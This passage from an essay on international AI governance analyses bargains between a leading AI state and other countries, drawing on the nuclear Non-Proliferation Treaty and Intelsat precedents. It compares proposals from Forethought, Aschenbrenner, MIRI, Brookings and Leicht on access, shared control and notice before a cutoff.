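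The subordinate could try to save the arrangement by ceding more. Suppose the dominant state's gain is proportional to the rights ceded. Rights worth 5 used to bring it 6, or 1.2 per unit, and now bring 2, or 0.4 per unit. The dominant state therefore needs at least 7.5 units to cover its costs of 3. The subordinate will cede up to 8, so a deal is still possible, but neither state would gain much from it.

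The table shows what happens if the subordinate's outside option also collapses, for instance because no other supplier's AI can defend it.

| Situation | Most the subordinate will cede | Dominant state's gain at that price | After its costs of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No decisive lead, outside option 4 | 8 | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Decisive lead, outside option 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Decisive lead, outside option 0 | 12 | 4.8 | 1.8 |

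In the last row, the arrangement benefits the dominant state again, so a dominant state that was about to withdraw could keep the arrangement going by making refusal worse for the subordinate state.

The cost may not stay at 3. Repairing widely used software to protect a hundred countries costs little more than doing so for one, but self-restraint costs more as opportunities to exploit others grow.

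The leading state may also continue to need other countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the American industry with lithography machines, optics, measuring equipment, wafers and memory. Companies need foreign customers too. Anthropic said in The Economist that 80 percent of its consumer use was overseas, which it would lose if it served only Americans.

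The United States' need for its partners' chips and machines can shrink. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) advises governments to build domestic supply chains for AI chips, because those that rely only on Taiwan could lose their supply in a crisis. If the United States follows that advice, its partners lose leverage. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, who favors mutual dependence, warns that the United States will rebuild allied factories' capacity at home unless those factories modernize to work closely with frontier models. Suppliers of chips and machines should therefore bargain early.

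Other states' restraint would stay valuable for longer, because a leading state cannot produce it alone. A laboratory anywhere could release a pathogen or lose control of an AI system, and *Superintelligence Strategy* holds that every country has an interest in keeping such capabilities from rogue actors. But the leading state could try to obtain restraint through sabotage and threats instead of offering something in return. Lake would answer that recognized authority takes fewer resources than force, though superintelligence might make surveillance and sabotage easy too.

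### The nuclear precedent

States have traded restraint for technology before. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, has five main terms:

- The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but may not help others get them, and all other members give up the right to build one.
- Members without weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear material.
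- Every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those with the technology should share it.
- All members must negotiate in good faith toward ending the arms race and toward disarmament.
- A member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

Members receive part of the benefit from one another. West Germany's promise not to build a bomb was probably worth more to its neighbors than any help with reactors.

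Non-nuclear states have long complained that the nuclear states have not kept their side of the bargain. The world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. The number has since fallen to about 12,000, but all five nuclear states still have weapons and are modernizing them. Project Ploughshares (2025), a Canadian peace organization, notes that critics call the disarmament article vague and poorly implemented, although the International Court of Justice found in 1996 that it obliges states to take positive steps. Global Affairs Canada's *Nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation* lists the promises that followed. The thirteen practical steps agreed in 2000 included an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear states to eliminate their arsenals and a commitment to bring a treaty banning nuclear tests into force. That treaty is still not in force. Members agreed on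 a 64-item plan in 2010, but failed to agree on next steps in 2015 and 2022.

The technology side of the bargain has weakened too. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers, at American urging, exempted India from their export rules, so a country that had never joined the treaty and had tested weapons could buy reactors and fuel. Ukraine, by contrast, sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia and joined the treaty in 1994, and in return Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Moscow had always controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine's outside option of keeping the warheads was weaker than it looked, but governments considering a similar exchange over AI will remember that Russia broke its promise.

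Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), inspectors check whether Brazil is diverting uranium, but no inspector checks whether Washington is negotiating disarmament in good faith, and the treaty sets no deadline for finishing. An AI contract that copied the NPT would open every state's data centers to inspection except the leading state's, which matter most. A better contract would also open the leading state's data centers and set dates by which it must share what it promised.

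The treaty has still lasted. North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal, and nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. Members evidently valued one another's restraint and American protection enough to tolerate a broken promise on disarmament.

A country can run a nuclear reactor without being able to build a bomb, but an AI model that can repair software can also attack it. The leading state can deal with this by keeping the model on its own computers and selling access over the internet. However, it could then cut off that access if relations soured, whereas a reactor keeps working as long as its owner has fuel.

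### A shared project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought, a research group in Oxford that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published the most detailed proposal. It models the project on Intelsat, the organization that ran the first global satellite communications network.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States shared satellite technology it could have deployed alone. The United States had a large technological lead, and COMSAT, the company it had created for the purpose, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any international agreement existed. European governments considered building a rival system but concluded that they could not. The United States still shared the technology because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and because satellites are useless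 without ground stations in other countries. Legitimacy and access to territory were enough to keep G high without any threat from the partners.

Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so some Europeans had to agree. The United States also promised to renegotiate, and it kept that promise, though the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its vote at 40 percent and ended COMSAT's management of the system. The American interest in legitimacy had depended partly on having a rival. Once the Cold War ended, the United States cared less about winning over poorer countries, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

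In Forethought's version for AGI, the founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project, hire one or more companies to build the system, and invite other countries, including China, to join. Nonmembers that stopped frontier training would be "in good standing" and get cheap but restricted access, trade in AI products, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the profits. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade.

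| Holder | Share of equity |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 52 percent |
| The other eight founders, together | 15 percent |
| Countries in good standing | 10 percent |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23 percent |

Half of the 10 percent is split equally among countries, and the other half is divided by population. If the project earned $1 trillion in a year and about 190 countries qualified, Micronesia would receive roughly $260 million, more than its average annual aid under its compact with the United States. That comes to about $2,600 a person. Nigeria would receive about $1.7 billion, or $7 a person. A formula that pays small states this well might win votes in an international assembly, but it would do little for most of the world's poor.

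A simple majority decides most questions, so the United States would decide them alone and run the project day to day. Other countries would influence relatively few decisions. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or declaring a country out of good standing, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States and all eight partners together have 67 percent of the votes, barely enough. But companies that buy shares get no votes. If they bought the entire 23 percent, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 percent, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The founders' agreement would then be the only check, and the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits it. Amending the treaty is itself a major decision, so under that draft the United States could then amend it alone and remove the other protections.

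Forethought's proposal relies on physical controls as well as votes. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of each founding member could shut down any data center with a kill switch. The project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and split them so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founding members agreed. No court or Congress could offer allies a comparable guarantee. But the other half of the data centers would be in the United States, where American engineers might disable the switches. The weights also have to be unencrypted while a model runs, so someone could copy them.

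The draft has no clause on withdrawal, but it provides for new, definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Delay helped the partners in Intelsat because their technology was improving. After AGI, the partners might be renegotiating when the United States needed them least and they had no alternative. They would do better to settle the later terms before the project began.

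### An offer from the winning side

In *The Project*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes two circles of countries. An inner alliance of democracies would build superintelligence together, bringing in Britain for its researchers, and Japan and South Korea for their chips. A much wider group, including non-democracies, would get the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance will not use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, the countries in this wider group would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept restrictions on technology with military uses. He cites the IAEA and the NPT as models.

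Aschenbrenner would make the offer to China and other adversaries once it was clear that the United States would win, because they would have no option but to accept. In terms of the two conditions, their outside option would then be at its lowest and American need for their compliance nearly at its lowest. He says the winner would still want a deal because rivals facing defeat might attack the data centers or start a war. That gives the United States a strong reason to be generous, but he also argues that superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. If he is right, that reason disappears soon after the deal is signed, and the wider group has only the alliance's promise to rely on.

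His model for the inner alliance is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to develop the atomic bomb together and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know about the agreement, barred the United States from sharing atomic weapons information even with Britain. In 1948 Britain gave up its right to consent. It then built its own bomb, and full cooperation resumed in 1958, after it had tested a hydrogen bomb. This history is a warning to American allies, because Britain regained its access by improving its outside option, and few of them could do the same with superintelligence.

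Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, reject the race on which Aschenbrenner's offer depends. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the size of training runs and dangerous research, with strict verification because the two do not trust each other. Everyone would keep the safe AI systems that already exist. The two leading states would provide order mainly by restraining themselves, which an ordinary subordinate could never demand of them. Aschenbrenner calls hope for such a treaty "fanciful," since a country that cheated for a few months could gain a decisive advantage. He and Scher's group disagree partly about whether inspectors could detect cheating in time.

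### Bargaining together

Middle-sized countries can also strengthen their position before anyone offers them a contract. Uppsala University (2026) suggests that a few "bridge powers" first share the costs of frontier AI, access to it and the key decisions, and then admit others. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that they pool pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It argues that they could then try to reach the frontier by betting on promising approaches that do not require matching American scale. It also argues that there is a market for reliable AI in industries that cannot risk errors.

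Brookings wants a more modest arrangement, which it calls modular sovereignty. Countries would share what requires scale, such as major training runs and computing power, and keep control of their own applications. They would also promise to buy from one another, so that the shared projects have customers. Brookings would concentrate on systems in hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where a buyer may care more about who controls the software than about its price.

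Suppose a pooled effort raises each member's outside option from 4 to 6. The most a member would cede to the United States then falls from 8 to 6, even if the member never uses that option. The fallback can therefore be worth funding even if it is worse than the American product.

Leicht estimates that a joint frontier model would cost roughly $500 billion. That is about 1.5 percent of the combined annual output of the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada, or 0.3 percent a year over five years. The amount is affordable compared with NATO members' defense commitments, but five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone. Europe has also been scaling back its plans. In February 2025 it spoke of €20 billion for very large AI computing centers, but the tender it opened in July 2026 offered up to €10 billion of public money.

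The chips are harder to replace than the money. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organizations, plans to train models for robots on about 27,500 of Nvidia's newest processors, so American export rules would still apply to it. Brookings expects Washington to react to a serious joint effort with license conditions, tariffs or pressure through security ties. Brookings recommends stockpiling chips and writing software that can run on different suppliers' hardware. It advises against using European machines or Korean memory as a threat, and would prefer both sides to treat their mutual dependence as a reason for restraint. Forethought's less cautious list of ways to persuade the United States to share control includes withholding chip-making equipment, supplying China instead and starting a rival program, though Forethought admits that many of these are far outside what governments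 would now consider.

### Notice before a cutoff

A contract could begin with something much smaller than a shared project. In Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, he distinguishes three dangers for a country that imports AI, with a different remedy for each:

| Danger | How it happens | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overcharging | The supplier raises prices or sells a weaker version | Software that can switch between models |
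| Shortage | The supplier moves scarce computing power to other uses | Several suppliers in different countries, and some computing power at home |
| Cutoff | The supplier or its government ends access | Secure domestic data centers for vital uses, and an allied model in reserve |

In that essay he treated a cutoff as a distant possibility and thought middle powers would waste their money trying to build frontier models. After the order of June 2026, Leicht argued in *The Moonshot* (2026) that a real sovereign alternative had never been tried. He was struck that Washington had cut off its allies for domestic reasons, without seriously considering the effect on them.

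A promise of notice addresses this sort of carelessness. Suppose a hospital system needs 90 days to move to another model, and access is worth 12 a year. If access is cut off suddenly, the hospital system loses about 3. With 60 days' notice, it goes without access for only 30 days and loses about 1. The promise would be a small burden on the supplying state in ordinary times. Chatham House recommends a broader version, in which countries trade specialized capabilities to AI companies for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power.

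A government that believes a model is helping people make weapons will not wait 60 days. It would insist on an emergency exception, and if it alone decided what counted as an emergency, it would keep the residual right that the promise was meant to limit. The parties could narrow the exception by letting hospitals and power grids keep an older version of the model during the emergency, or by requiring the government to explain its reasons to partners within days. Having to compensate them would discourage the government from using the exception frivolously.

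The proposals differ most in who decides what the agreement leaves open.

| Proposal | What it supplies | What others give | Who decides unforeseen cases | How a partner leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Profits, limited access, a promise not to violate sovereignty | Frontier training outside the project; money | The United States, except on major decisions | No clause; new terms after AGI or by 2045 |
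| Wider benefit-sharing (Situational Awareness) | Peaceful uses, a promise of no offensive use | Their own superintelligence projects; some military uses | The leading coalition | No procedure; American power enforces the terms |
| Modular sovereignty (Brookings) | Shared computing power, models and customers | Money, data, commitments to buy | The members together | Moves its software to another supplier |
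| Access contracts with notice (Leicht and Chatham House on long-term access) | Predictable access | Payment or specialized capabilities | The company, unless its government intervenes | Switches supplier when the contract ends |

The first two promise the most order but give partners the least control over it. Modular sovereignty and access contracts provide less order but preserve partners' outside option, which protects them better if a decisive lead lets the leading state break its promises with little consequence.

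### When companies hold the technology

This assumes that a state has the technology to offer. In 2026 private companies built and owned the frontier models, so Washington was arguably in no position to promise access to them. It can stop a company from serving foreigners, as it did in June, but it would find it much harder to make a company serve them well, at a fair price, for twenty years.

Aschenbrenner thinks this problem will solve itself, because governments will take charge of superintelligence once they understand it. He doubts that startups can keep foreign spies from stealing their models or resist commercial pressure to cut corners on safety. He points out that private companies make components for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one. He also expected leading laboratories to merge and democracies to form a coalition. Neither had happened by May 2026,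 when *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared his forecasts with events.

Intelsat shows that a government can also make such promises through a company. Telephone companies owned half of COMSAT and the public owned the other half, and the US president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT managed the satellites for the first fifteen years while governments voted on policy. Forethought likewise proposes hiring an existing AI company. Leicht recommends economy-wide agreements between governments and developers, and sees OpenAI's deals with individual countries as an early but limited form of them.

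A foreign government benefits from contracting with a company because it can sue the company for breach. But the company can usually defend itself by showing that its own government ordered the breach. A guarantee of access therefore needs both the company's promise to supply and its government's promise not to forbid the supply without notice.

Companies may also supply order themselves. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic provided, on its own terms, a kind of security that states used to provide. This falls well short of authority, because a bank that dislikes the terms can go to a competitor and nobody thinks it has a duty to stay. That would change if one company had a decisive lead, since its customers would have no competitor to go to and no vote on its board.

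For now, foreign customers give the companies a reason to resist their own government. Anthropic called the concern behind the June order overblown, and the order's legal basis was unclear. A company with most of its users abroad has more to lose from such orders than the officials who issue them, and long contracts with foreign governments would give it even more to lose.
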